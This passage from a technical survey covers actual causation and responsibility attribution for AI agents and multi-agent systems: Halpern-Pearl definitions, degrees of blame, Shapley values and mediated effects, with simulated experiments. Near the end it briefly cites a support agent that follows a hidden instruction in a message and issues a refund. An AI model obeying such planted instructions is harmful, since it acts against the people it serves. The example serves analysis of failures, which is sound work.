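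The modified definition's answers still depend on which variables the model contains. In the forest fire, it returns the lightning and the match as a pair, as the but-for test does. But suppose we add variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning only, from the match only, or from both. We can then hold "lightning only" and "match only" at their actual value, which is no, and remove the lightning. There is then no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Halpern considers this dependence desirable, because someone who includes such variables presumably cares how the fire started. Two engineers who log the same run of a policy in different detail can therefore correctly identify different causes.

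### The bodyguard and the assassin

Halpern gives an example that the modified definition does not handle well by itself. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, and would not have done so without the antidote. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though it only neutralised a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

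Halpern's remedy is to consider what is normal, an idea that Halpern (2008) introduced in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* to repair an earlier version of the definition. We rank imaginable worlds by how normal they are, and accept a cause only if the world that demonstrates it is at least as normal as the actual one. In the coffee example, that world contains an assassin who poisons coffee with no antidote in it, which contradicts the story, so we reject that world and no longer count the antidote as a cause.

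Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the story so that this remedy fails. The victim now has a glass of water and a glass of wine, and the bodyguard puts the antidote in one of them. The assassin watches and puts the poison in the other glass, because the antidote works only if it is in the same glass as the poison. In the run to be explained, the antidote goes into the water, the poison goes into the wine, and the victim dies.

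The assassin's action is a but-for cause, because poisoning the water, which contained the antidote, would have been harmless. The bodyguard's action is also a cause under the modified definition, because if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim by putting the antidote in the wine, since the assassin would have seen it and poisoned the water.

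Excluding abnormal worlds does not help. The victim survives only if both substances end up in the same glass, and an assassin who watches and wants to kill would never let that happen. If we exclude such worlds, we lose the unwanted cause, but we also lose the assassin's action and have no cause of death at all. The normality of the assassin's behaviour can't separate the two causes, because the worlds that demonstrate them require the same lapse from the assassin. Similarly, in the two-bridge example, the robot goes against its policy in the world where it skips both bridges. If we exclude such worlds, crossing the first bridge is no longer a cause.

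Halpern's answer is defensible. The modified definition rests on the principle that only what happened in the actual situation should matter, and the poison did go into the wine. Given that, it is true that the victim died because the antidote was in the wrong glass, and an investigator who wanted to know why the antidote failed would need to know this. In the 2015 paper, Halpern claims only that the definition is useful, not that it is the right one, and expects some cases to need further ideas, such as normality or degrees of responsibility.

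Still, someone repairing a policy needs to know which changes would have helped. If we retrained the bodyguard to choose the wine, the victim would still die. Policies that react to each other often create this situation, as when a striker sees the goalkeeper dive left and shoots right.

### Adding what each agent knew

Triantafyllou and colleagues draw two requirements from these examples. Under the first, which they call counterfactual eligibility, an action may be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined run as in the real one. The but-for test violates this requirement in the two-bridge example. The robot stayed off the second bridge because it had already crossed the first. In the imagined run it has not crossed the first, so it faces a different decision at the second.

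The other requirement is that the cause and its contingency, taken together, be minimal. The modified definition requires only the cause to be minimal. In the two-glasses example, the bodyguard's action and its contingency together include both agents' actions. The assassin's action is enough by itself, so the larger combination is not minimal and this requirement rules it out.

Their own definition, from 2022, builds in both requirements. A set of actions $\vec A$ is an actual cause, under a contingency $\vec W$ that also consists of actions, if:

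1. the actions in $\vec A$ and $\vec W$ together form a but-for cause;
2. for every action in $\vec A$, the agent's information state is the same in the imagined run as in the actual run;
3. for every action in $\vec W$, the agent's information state is different in the imagined run.

In practice, we find a but-for cause and then divide its actions into the cause, where the agent would have faced the same situation, and the contingency, where it would not. In the two-bridges example, the but-for cause contains both steps. The robot has the same information at the first step in both runs, so crossing the first bridge is the cause. Its information has changed by the second step, so that step is the contingency. In the two-glasses example, the assassin's action is the only cause, because it is a but-for cause by itself and no minimal but-for cause includes the bodyguard's action.

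This definition lets the contingency take values that never occurred, which the modified Halpern-Pearl definition does not allow. Such values are sometimes necessary because an agent in a changed situation may need to do something it did not do in the actual run. For example, a card player who keeps a high card early in a game may have to play it later to win.

The definition's result depends heavily on what we say the agent knew. Suppose a language-model agent makes two mistakes in an invoice. Either alone would make the total wrong, and the agent would have made the second even without the first. If the agent can't see its first entry when it writes the second, correcting the first doesn't change its information, and the cause is the two mistakes together. If its context contains everything it has written so far, correcting the first entry changes its information when it writes the second.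 The second mistake then becomes part of the contingency, and the first is the only cause. The other two definitions return both mistakes in either case, which is what somebody repairing the agent would want to know.

### Degree of responsibility

All three definitions give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to express the idea that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. They define the degree of responsibility of an event as

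$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the event. Events that are not causes get 0. In the 6–5 vote, every vote for the winner already decides the result, so $k = 0$ and each has degree 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people must switch before any one vote matters, which gives 1/6.

This formula suits the older definitions, which let us change the contingency. In the modified definition we only hold variables still, so $k$ would always be zero for a cause consisting of one event. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a version that also counts the variables we hold:

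$$\frac{1}{|\vec X| + |\vec W|}$$

Here $\vec X$ is the cause that contains the event and $\vec W$ is its contingency, and we choose them to make their total size as small as possible. If a plan needs two tasks and nobody performs either, the two failures together are the cause and each has degree 1/2. With ten tasks, each failure would have degree 1/10.

For the two bridges, the cause and the contingency each contain one action, so the robot's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent could lower its responsibility by becoming more reckless. If the policy took the safe path whenever it skipped the first bridge, the crossing would need no contingency and the robot's degree would be 1. Its degree falls to 1/2 only because it would have made the same mistake at the next bridge. With ten icy bridges and a policy that would try each in turn, its degree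 would fall to 1/10.

They correct this by no longer counting an agent's own actions in the contingency. For one cause and its contingency, agent $i$ gets

$$\frac{m_i}{|\vec A| + |\vec W| - w_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and $w_i$ is the number in the contingency. For the two bridges this is $1/(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$.

| Formula | Policy would cross the second bridge | Policy would take the path |
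|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, counting only changed variables | 1 | 1 |
| Alechina and colleagues, counting held variables too | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues, ignoring the agent's own contingency | 1 | 1 |

If a different robot would have picked up the parcel and crossed the second bridge, the contingency would belong to that other agent, and the first robot's degree would still be 1/2 under the revised formula. This seems fair because the first robot could not have saved the parcel on its own.

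The 2022 revision also averages over all causes and contingencies, with weights that the user chooses, whereas the older formulas use only the cause that gives the agent its highest degree. The degrees of different agents need not add up to 1, unlike Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors.

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone could have foreseen. To account for foresight, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. Likewise, a robot that crosses a single bridge knowing only that ice is present one time in five has responsibility 1 for the broken parcel and blame 0.2.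 Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care less about what a doctor knew than about what the doctor should have known. If the robot had an ice sensor and ignored it, we could calculate its blame from the reading it should have used.

### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested whether puzzles like the poisoned glasses and icy bridges are too rare to matter in practice, using TeamGoofspiel, a card game for two teams of two. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to $N$. In each round, somebody turns over a prize card, also numbered 1 to $N$, and all four players reveal a card at the same time. The team with the higher total wins the prize's value in points, and neither team scores if they tie. After $N$ rounds, the team with more points wins.

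The researchers treated the two players on one team as the agents and their opponents as part of the environment. Each player knows its own hand, the current prize and whether its team is ahead. One agent plays the card that matches the prize if it still has that card. If not, it plays a lower card when its team is ahead and a higher one otherwise. The other agent plays its highest card for valuable prizes and its lowest card for the rest. The opponents choose partly at random. The researchers knew every policy and every random draw, so they could replay each game exactly.

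The first example is a single game with five cards, in which the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. All four players matched every prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Under the 2022 definition, the agents could have won in 19 ways, counting each combination of cause, alternative and contingency. For example, if the first agent had given up the opening prize by playing a 1 instead of its 5, its team would have won by one point. The second agent could also have opened with a lower card, but its team would have won only if one later action had changed too.

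Which agent was more responsible for failing to win depends on the formula used, even when the run and the definition of a cause stay the same. If we use only the cause that gives each agent its highest degree of responsibility, and count every action in the contingency, the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 1/2. If we apply the revised formula and average over the nine distinct causes, using the contingency that gives each agent the highest degree, both get 0.48. If we average over all 19 combinations, the first agent gets 0.32 and the second gets 0.61, which reverses the first ranking. Anyone who reports a degree of responsibility should therefore also report the formula behind it.

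For the main experiment, the researchers generated 50 games at each of five sizes, from four cards to eight, keeping only games that the agents failed to win. They searched for every cause under each definition, limiting the cause and contingency to four actions in total. They then counted how often the but-for test and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition broke the two requirements.

In the six-card game, the two agents take a total of 12 actions. Judged by counterfactual eligibility, in at least half of the games the modified definition wrongly included two or more of these actions in a cause, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more. The modified definition also returned at least four causes that were not minimal when taken together with their contingencies, in games that mostly had at least 13 causes.

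One of these violations comes from the five-card game. The modified definition returns a cause that includes the first agent's actions in the second and third rounds. In the actual game, the agent began the third round holding cards 1, 2 and 3, but in the imagined game it has already played its 1 and holds 2, 3 and 4. The 2022 definition treats the agent's third-round choice, which came from a different hand, as a contingency.

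To see whether the violations matter, the researchers corrected the lists of causes and recalculated the agents' responsibility. In the game with the largest change for each method, the two agents' degrees of responsibility changed by a total of 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method. The older responsibility formula was the most sensitive to ineligible actions. But correcting for causes that weren't minimal changed its results in only 1 of the 250 games, because the formula already uses the smallest combination and larger ones rarely affect it.

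The experiment shows that the choice of definition often matters in an ordinary game. It can't show which definition is right, because the researchers wrote the two requirements and designed their own definition to meet them. They didn't ask people which actions they would blame. The 50 to 112 percent range describes only the most extreme games.

### The cost of finding causes

The TeamGoofspiel study limited the size of causes partly to keep the results readable, but the search also takes a lot of computation. With 12 actions, there are 793 sets of one to four actions, and each action has several alternatives. Without a size limit, the number of possible sets roughly doubles with each additional action in the run.

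Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. We can check a given alternative and contingency with one replay, but every known method for finding them takes exponential time in the worst case. When the suspected cause is a set of events, the problem becomes $D^P$-complete, because we must also rule out every smaller set. The two older versions of the definition are harder still, because they allow contingencies that never occurred and so need an extra condition that must hold for many subsets of the variables.

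Finding causes is easier in some kinds of model. Alechina and colleagues proved that it takes polynomial time if no equation contains a "not", which is true of many team plans, where each task depends only on earlier tasks succeeding. Calculating degrees of responsibility remains NP-complete for these plans, unless there is only one way to satisfy each task's requirements. According to *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), the modified definition also takes polynomial time in fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, while both older versions are NP-complete there. Reactive policies usually fall outside the class that Alechina and colleagues studied. Even our delivery robot's policy contains a "not", because the robot crosses the second bridge only if it has not crossed the first.

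For general models, Woydt and colleagues published the first algorithm guaranteed to find all causes, and only causes, under the modified definition. Earlier exact methods returned only one smallest cause. The new algorithm starts from the outcomes that did not occur and works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values could have produced them, which avoids trying every alternative value of every variable. In tests on random models with true-or-false variables, it was practical for up to 15 variables, but a run of a policy can easily contain thousands.

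Methods that give up the guarantee can handle larger problems. In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) offer a polynomial-time search that finds approximately the right set of causes and works on models with chance or with more than two values per variable. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, on simplified versions of the system that the method refines as needed. The method found probable causes of safety violations in two standard control tasks, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, and in a simulated F-16 autopilot. The paper leaves decision processes with a free choice of actions and partial observation to future work.

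Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, designed a search for runs of several agents, using the 2022 definition. The search builds a set of changes one at a time, choosing a time step, then an agent, then an alternative action. After each change, it either tests the set or adds another change. Once a set prevents the outcome, the search skips every larger set that contains it, since none of those can be minimal. It mostly explores branches that have already produced high degrees of responsibility or brought the losing team closer to winning.

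The researchers tested the search on TeamGoofspiel and on versions of the card games Euchre and Spades. With ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. Checking every possibility in a single game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades. Those larger figures include the steps needed to prove that the answer is complete, and a simple exhaustive search that uses the same tree also reaches the right answer long before it finishes. The new search typically needed at least 30 percent fewer steps than the simple search to reach that answer, and in one setting almost five times fewer. A user who stops either search early cannot know whether a smaller cause remains.

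In a second test, the researchers hid the random draws, inferred ten possible versions of them from each recorded game, and averaged the resulting degrees of responsibility. In more than three quarters of the trials, no agent's degree was off by more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many errors remained even with enough computation to solve each inferred version exactly, because the recorded game was compatible with different causes.

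### When almost everything is a cause

If a vehicle crashes at step 100 but would have avoided the crash by turning down another road at step 3, then driving straight on at step 3 is a but-for cause of the crash, and therefore a cause under the other two definitions. So is the action at any other step if a different choice then would have kept the vehicle off the stretch of road where it crashed. Under all three tests, an action is a cause if some alternative would have prevented the outcome, however strange that alternative is. We can reduce the number of causes by allowing only alternatives that a chosen baseline policy might take.

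Chuck and colleagues address the same problem for objects in the environment. When a robot pushes a block across a table, every other object in the room is a but-for cause of the block's movement, because each could have blocked its path. Philosophers call this the Queen of England problem. If you don't water your flowers and they die, the Queen is also a but-for cause, since she could have watered them.

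Their solution, the functional actual cause, doesn't require anyone to rank worlds by normality. It divides all possible states into regions according to which variables affect the outcome there. When an obstacle is far behind the block, only the position of the pushing robot matters. When it is directly in front, both positions matter. A variable can be a cause only if it matters in the region that contains the actual state. Many such divisions are possible, and the definition selects the one with the lowest value of

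$$\sum_k |\mathcal I_k|\,|\mathbf b_k|$$

where $|\mathcal I_k|$ is the number of states in region $k$ and $|\mathbf b_k|$ is the number of variables that matter there. Minimising this sum makes the regions with many causes as small as possible. In a tiny version of the task with 12 states, the obstacle is a cause only in the two where it stands directly in front of the moving object.

Listing all divisions is impossible for continuous positions, so Chuck and colleagues train two neural networks on recorded data. One looks at a state $s_i$ and selects the variables that matter, $h(s_i)$. The other, $f$, predicts the outcome $y_i$ from those variables alone. Training minimises

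$$\sum_i \Big( |h(s_i)| + \beta\, \lVert f(s_i, h(s_i)) - y_i \rVert \Big)$$

so the first network selects as few variables as it can without spoiling the prediction. The number $\beta$ sets how much accuracy counts against brevity.

They compared this method with three others that reinforcement-learning researchers use to detect which objects influence each other. One measures how sensitive a predicted outcome is to small changes in each variable (its gradient). Another uses a neural network's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it draws on each input. The third replaces a variable with random values and measures how much the predicted outcome varies. Each of these needs a threshold, and the researchers used the one that worked best in each test. The table shows the percentage of errors in identifying the true causes.

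| Test | Functional actual causes | Gradient | Attention | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one possible cause | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| Artificial data, three possible causes | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Artificial data, one possible cause with 20 dimensions | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43 | 45 |
| Pushing a block among obstacles | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Small version of the video game Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

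The new method made the fewest errors in every test, although its lead over the gradient method with 20 dimensions is too small to mean much. Without careful tuning, training can settle on the useless answer that everything is a cause or that nothing is. In the pushing task and Breakout, the true causes came from the simulator's record of which objects interacted.

Each of these tests covers a single moment in Breakout, for example by checking whether the paddle or a brick changed the ball's path. A lost game involves many such moments, and the method does not identify which of the policy's earlier moves let the ball get past the paddle.

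## Dividing an outcome among several actions and agents

A lost game or a failed task usually has several causes, and an engineer or an insurer may want to know how much each one contributed. The effect of one action can depend on the others, so if we change one action at a time and treat each improvement as that action's share, the shares often don't add up to the whole.

### Why single effects do not add up

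Suppose a language-model agent's run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and in the recorded run both did. If we redraw either step from the unchanged policy, it goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. Redrawing both gives a failure probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The recorded steps made failure certain, so together they raised its probability by 0.91, the total to divide between them.

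If we redraw only the first step and hold the second as recorded, the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The second step also has an effect of 0.7, so the two add up to 1.4. This sum is too large because the failure needed both mistakes, and we have counted most of their combined effect twice. If we instead measure what each recorded step adds when we redraw the other one, we get 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 for each step, and the sum of 0.42 is too small.

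This case comes from *Causal Agent Replay*, whose one-step method redraws the changed step and everything after it. Redrawing the first step therefore also redraws the second, and has an effect of 0.91. Redrawing the second step has an effect of 0.7, so the two effects total 1.61.

Single effects can also miss an overdetermined failure completely. If either mistake is enough by itself, both steps have an effect of zero.

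### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it together. We add the players one at a time, credit each with the change in payoff when it is added, and average each player's credit over all possible orders. In the two-step case, we begin with both steps redrawn and restore the recorded ones one at a time. Whichever step is restored first adds 0.21 and whichever is restored second adds 0.7, so each gets (0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455, for a total of 0.91.

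In general, let $N$ be the set of $n$ contributors, which may be actions or agents. For any subset $S$, called a coalition, let $v(S)$ be the outcome when the members of $S$ act as they did and a baseline replaces everyone else. The Shapley value of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The same formula can divide credit for a single decision among the inputs the policy observed. It can also assign credit during training, as in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), where a baseline policy supplies the default actions.

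| The run fails | Total to divide | Effect of one step, other held as recorded | Effect of one step, other redrawn | Shapley value of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if both steps go wrong | 0.91 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| If either step goes wrong | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 |

*Causal Agent Replay* estimated the first row by simulation, with a third step that had no influence, and obtained 0.44, 0.45 and roughly 0.

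*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested both kinds of failure in simulated payment systems. Sharma began with cases that an agent handled without loss, then disrupted messages, for example by dropping or delaying them, until the agent lost money. In 126 episodes, two faults caused a loss only in combination. Repairing one message at a time found the cause in all of these, because either repair removed the loss. In another 70 episodes, either fault alone was enough to cause the loss, and the same method found none of the causes. Shapley values found the causes in every episode of both kinds.

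Sharma also reports that 27.8 percent of episodes did not decompose into separate effects that add up. That rate depends on how often the fault generator produces interacting faults, so it is not an estimate of how common they are in real payment systems. The test attributed outcomes to messages rather than actions, and its agents were fixed programs rather than language models.

### What the axioms mean for blame

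Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. One of them, efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the whole difference between the recorded and baseline outcomes, so none of the loss is left unassigned or counted twice.

Symmetry requires equal shares for contributors that make the same difference to every coalition, regardless of seniority or who acted first. The null-player axiom assigns zero to a contributor that never changes the outcome, however careless its actions look. If a run ends with a broken parcel and a late fee, additivity lets us divide each cost separately and add the results.

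The part of a loss attributed to one cause can be negative. In Sharma's payment systems, some faults happened to protect an agent from its own bad policy, so repairing them would have increased the loss. Sharma calls the results signed allocations rather than shares because a share of minus 20 percent makes little sense.

The axioms don't guarantee that an agent reduces its blame by acting better. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) divides the gap between a team's average return and the best it could achieve. It calculates how much each group of agents could have gained by switching to its best policies while the other agents kept theirs.

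Suppose two robots can earn 10 by lifting a crate together. The first can also earn 2 by carrying a small box alone, but the second always stands idle. If the first robot tries to lift the crate anyway, the team earns nothing, 10 less than it could have. Changing only the first robot's policy could have gained 2, changing only the second's could have gained 10, and changing both could also have gained 10. The Shapley values therefore attribute 1 of the shortfall to the first robot and 9 to the second.

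Suppose the first robot carries the box instead. The team earns 2 and falls 8 short. Neither robot could improve on this alone, so the Shapley value splits the 8 equally. The first robot's blame rises from 1 to 4, even though carrying the box was its best action while its partner was idle.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable because no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom while also ensuring that an agent's blame never rises when it improves the team's return. They observed the problem in a gridworld where one agent could override another's moves. The overriding agent acted best when it had a correct model of its partner, but its blame under the Shapley value was not lowest in that case.

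They propose an alternative, average participation, which gives up efficiency. It takes what each group could have gained, splits it equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages the shares over all groups. With this method, the first robot's blame falls from 2.3 to 1.3 when it switches to the box. However, the method assigns only 2.7 of the 8 points lost.

Blaming each agent for what it could have gained alone also rewards improvement, but it brings back the problem of single effects. In another test, four agents all chose the wrong action. When one correct choice would have been enough, the agents' blame added up to more than the whole loss. When the task needed two correct choices, no agent received any blame.

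An investigator may also be uncertain about the agents' policies. Shapley values computed from a best guess of each policy typically give someone too much blame, and the error grows with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent the lowest blame that any plausible set of policies would imply. They name this requirement after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. The requirement protects agents from excess blame but again leaves more of the loss unassigned.

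### The cost of Shapley values

With $n$ contributors there are $2^n$ coalitions, and each requires at least one replay. Three agents form 8 coalitions, but if each action counts as a contributor, four agents acting for five steps take 20 actions, which form 1,048,576. If the policy or environment is random, each coalition needs more than one replay.

Sampling orders at random requires far fewer replays. For 20 actions, 1,000 sampled orders need about 20,000 replays, around a fiftieth of the number needed for exact scores. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested sampling on simulated economies and financial markets run by language models. They used four agents and five steps so that they could also calculate the exact scores. They compared the two sets of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns match perfectly.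 With 10 sampled orders, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the simulation and the language model. With 1,000, it was at least 0.99 in every setting.

Because the scores are additive, Tang and colleagues could sum them by agent, time step or type of behaviour without dividing the outcome again. They found that a small group of agents usually drove events such as market crashes.

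Larger systems are still difficult to analyze. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that published experiments with Shapley-type methods have at most 1,000 agents. Language models also make each replay slow. When Triantafyllou and colleagues replayed a system with one language model and two small trained policies, the language model took more than 90 percent of the computing time.

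### Direct and mediated effects

An action can affect the outcome directly, by changing the environment, or indirectly, through the later decisions that people and policies make in response. If a clinician changes a patient's drug and the patient recovers, the new drug may have worked, or the change may have led an AI system to recommend better treatment the next day. The total effect of the action includes both its direct and indirect effects.

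To separate them, let $Y(x, z)$ be the outcome when the action in question is $x$ but all later actions are the ones that would have followed $z$. Write $a$ for the actual action and $a'$ for the alternative, and keep the noise of the recorded run. Then

$$\text{total} = Y(a',a') - Y(a,a)$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(a',a) - Y(a,a)$$
$$\text{mediated} = Y(a,a') - Y(a,a)$$

The direct and mediated effects may not add up to the total effect, as the delivery robot with two icy bridges shows. Let $Y$ be 1 if the parcel breaks and 0 otherwise. Staying off the first bridge has a total effect of 0, as before. If we also keep the robot off the second bridge, the parcel survives, so the direct effect is −1. For the mediated effect, the robot crosses the first bridge as it did, then also crosses the second, as it would have done after skipping the first. The parcel still breaks, so this effect is 0, and the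 two effects sum to −1 rather than 0.

In their 2024 paper on total counterfactual effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues give a formula that always adds up. They call the direct effect state-specific and the mediated effect agent-specific. They replace the direct effect with a reverse version, which begins in the world with the alternative action and measures what would change if the environment received the original action but everyone still responded to the alternative. Averaging over the noise that fits the recorded run $\tau$, this gives

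$$\underbrace{\mathbb E[Y(a',a') - Y(a,a) \mid \tau]}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{\mathbb E[Y(a,a') - Y(a,a) \mid \tau]}_{\text{agent-specific effect}} - \underbrace{\mathbb E[Y(a,a') - Y(a',a') \mid \tau]}_{\text{reverse state-specific effect}}$$

The formula is true by algebra, since $Y(a,a')$ cancels. But we could equally subtract a reverse agent-specific effect from the ordinary state-specific one, and the two versions can divide the effect differently. For the two bridges, the published formula gives 0 − 0. An engineer would learn more from the other version, −1 − (−1), which shows that avoiding the first bridge would have saved the parcel but the robot's next decision would have broken it.

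### The sepsis case

For the simulated sepsis patient treated by a clinician and an AI system, giving vasopressors instead of ventilation at step 10 had a total effect of about 0.82. Triantafyllou and colleagues split this into an agent-specific effect of 0.374 and a reverse state-specific effect of −0.446, where subtracting the second from the first gives the total.

The first number means that if the patient had still received ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI had then acted as they would have after vasopressors, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.374. So 45.6 percent of the total effect comes through later decisions and 54.4 percent through the patient's condition.

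To divide the agent-specific part between the clinician and the AI, we need the effect that travels through each of them alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues define it using three imagined worlds:

1. The alternative action replaces the actual one, and everyone responds.
2. The actual action stands, and everyone acts as recorded.
3. The actual action stands, but the chosen agents copy their later actions from the first world while everyone else copies theirs from the second.

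The effect through the chosen agents is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second.

The three-world definition avoids two errors of a simpler approach, which keeps the AI's later actions fixed and traces the effect along particular arrows in the causal model. Consider a clinician who ignores the AI's advice and takes over only when the patient is in critical condition. If we trace only the path on which the clinician reacts to the advice itself, the effect is always zero, even though different advice could have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. If we add the path through the patient's condition, the method can credit a clinician who never intervenes.

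The effects through each agent still don't sum to the agents' combined effect, so Triantafyllou and colleagues divide that effect using the Shapley value. In the sepsis case, this attributes 26.5 percent of the total effect to the AI's later responses and about 19 percent to the clinician's. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted how the AI would respond should bear only the remaining 73.5 percent of the blame.

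They repeated the analysis on 600 simulated runs in which treatment failed. In these runs, 8,728 alternative actions would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. For these actions, the sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95 percent, while the Shapley values summed to the joint effect, as they do by definition.

Varying how much the clinician trusted the AI was more informative. As trust increased, the clinician's share of the effect fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. This is expected, because a clinician who never acts can't pass on any effect. The results depend on assuming noise monotonicity under an order of states and actions that nobody could check, but five other randomly chosen orders led to similar conclusions.

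The method also divides the state-specific part among the patient's later states, according to how much knowing the random draws at each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis case, almost all of the state-specific part goes to the state at step 13. This identifies the state we would most need to know to predict the effect, which may not be the state that contributed most to it. If nothing in the run is random, the method has no uncertainty to divide and stops.

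### A language-model planner

In a second experiment, a language model instructed two robots that fetched coloured objects and carried them to delivery points. Some coloured cells imposed random penalties, which were smaller for a robot carrying an object of the same colour. In the recorded run, both robots delivered pink objects. The researchers replayed the run and forced the second robot to pick up a green object. In response, the language model sent that robot to the green delivery point, and in one sampled replay the total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0.

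The Shapley value assigned the whole agent-specific effect to the second robot. The first robot received none of it because it didn't respond to the change. The planner responded but also received none, because it couldn't move objects itself. Changing the planner's instruction instead of the robot's action produced the same total effect, but all of it now passed through the second robot's response.

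The planner's zero is easy to misread, because its instruction did send the robot to the green delivery point, and someone repairing the system would want to know that. The method misses the instruction's effect because it copies the robot's later moves from the imagined run, and the robot makes those moves whatever the planner tells it.

### Comparing each agent with a baseline

We can also measure what a whole agent contributed, rather than one of its actions. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) replaces one agent at a time with a baseline policy and subtracts the resulting outcome from the actual one. In the experiments, the baseline picks actions at random, so the difference measures what the team gained from the agent's skill. MACIE learns a causal model from recorded runs to predict how the other agents would respond, and can use Shapley values to account for interactions among agents.

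Weinberg tested MACIE on four small tasks with two or three agents each, over 90 episodes in total. The agents followed simple scripted rules rather than trained policies. In a navigation task, the single effects for two agents were 4.20 and 5.80, which add up to 10.00, while the team gained 10.20 over the random baseline. The Shapley values were 4.87 and 5.33, which add up to 10.20. In a hunting task, one predator scored −8.33, meaning the team would have done better if that predator had moved at random.

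Other results are harder to trust. For a traffic-control task, the table of scores shows all three agents doing harm, but the discussion describes their contributions as positive. Weinberg also reports that MACIE is 50 to 100 times faster than earlier causal methods, but estimated those methods' running times from published results.

Chen et al. (2025), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, also use random actions, but they train a second set of policies instead of replacing each agent in turn. These policies learn to randomise as many actions as possible while changing the team's reward as little as possible. An agent is important if randomising its actions would change the reward. In seven tasks, the method's explanations reflected the agents' behaviour more faithfully than those of the methods they compared it with.

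### Do Shapley values explain anything?

One objection to Shapley values is that they average over coalitions that could never occur. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to issue a refund, and then calls the refund tool. Suppose the agent would always refuse if its decision were redrawn, and the tool call normally follows the decision. Holding either step as recorded is enough to produce the refund, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. But the call gets its 0.5 only because the average includes a run in which the agent decides to refuse the refund and then issues it anyway.

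Tang and colleagues' method creates similar runs by replacing the actions outside a coalition with safe ones chosen by experts. It keeps the actions inside the coalition as recorded, even when the situation has changed. For example, a trader who sold because prices had fallen will still sell in a run where prices never fell.

We could answer this by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The decision to refund would then get 1 and the tool call 0, which seems right. But this version drops the symmetry axiom, and Sharma cites work showing it can give counterintuitive results outside a restricted class of models.

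Another answer is to treat whole policies as the contributors, as MACIE does. A team with one random member is unusual, but we could run it, and every policy in it still responds to what it observes. A defender could also point out that tests for actual causes rely on strange worlds too, such as the one where the robot skips both bridges. Such worlds can be informative if the model is right about them. Assuming so is reasonable for a simulator but risky for a model learned from ordinary runs, which contain nothing similar.

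The other main objection is that axioms for dividing money fairly need not reflect causation. Suppose the baseline in the two-bridge example is staying off the first bridge, and the policy chooses the second step unless we fix it to the recorded action. The parcel breaks in both the recorded run and the baseline run, so efficiency requires the values to sum to zero. Crossing the first bridge gets 0.5 and staying off the second gets −0.5. Yet the parcel broke on the first bridge, and crossing it is a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

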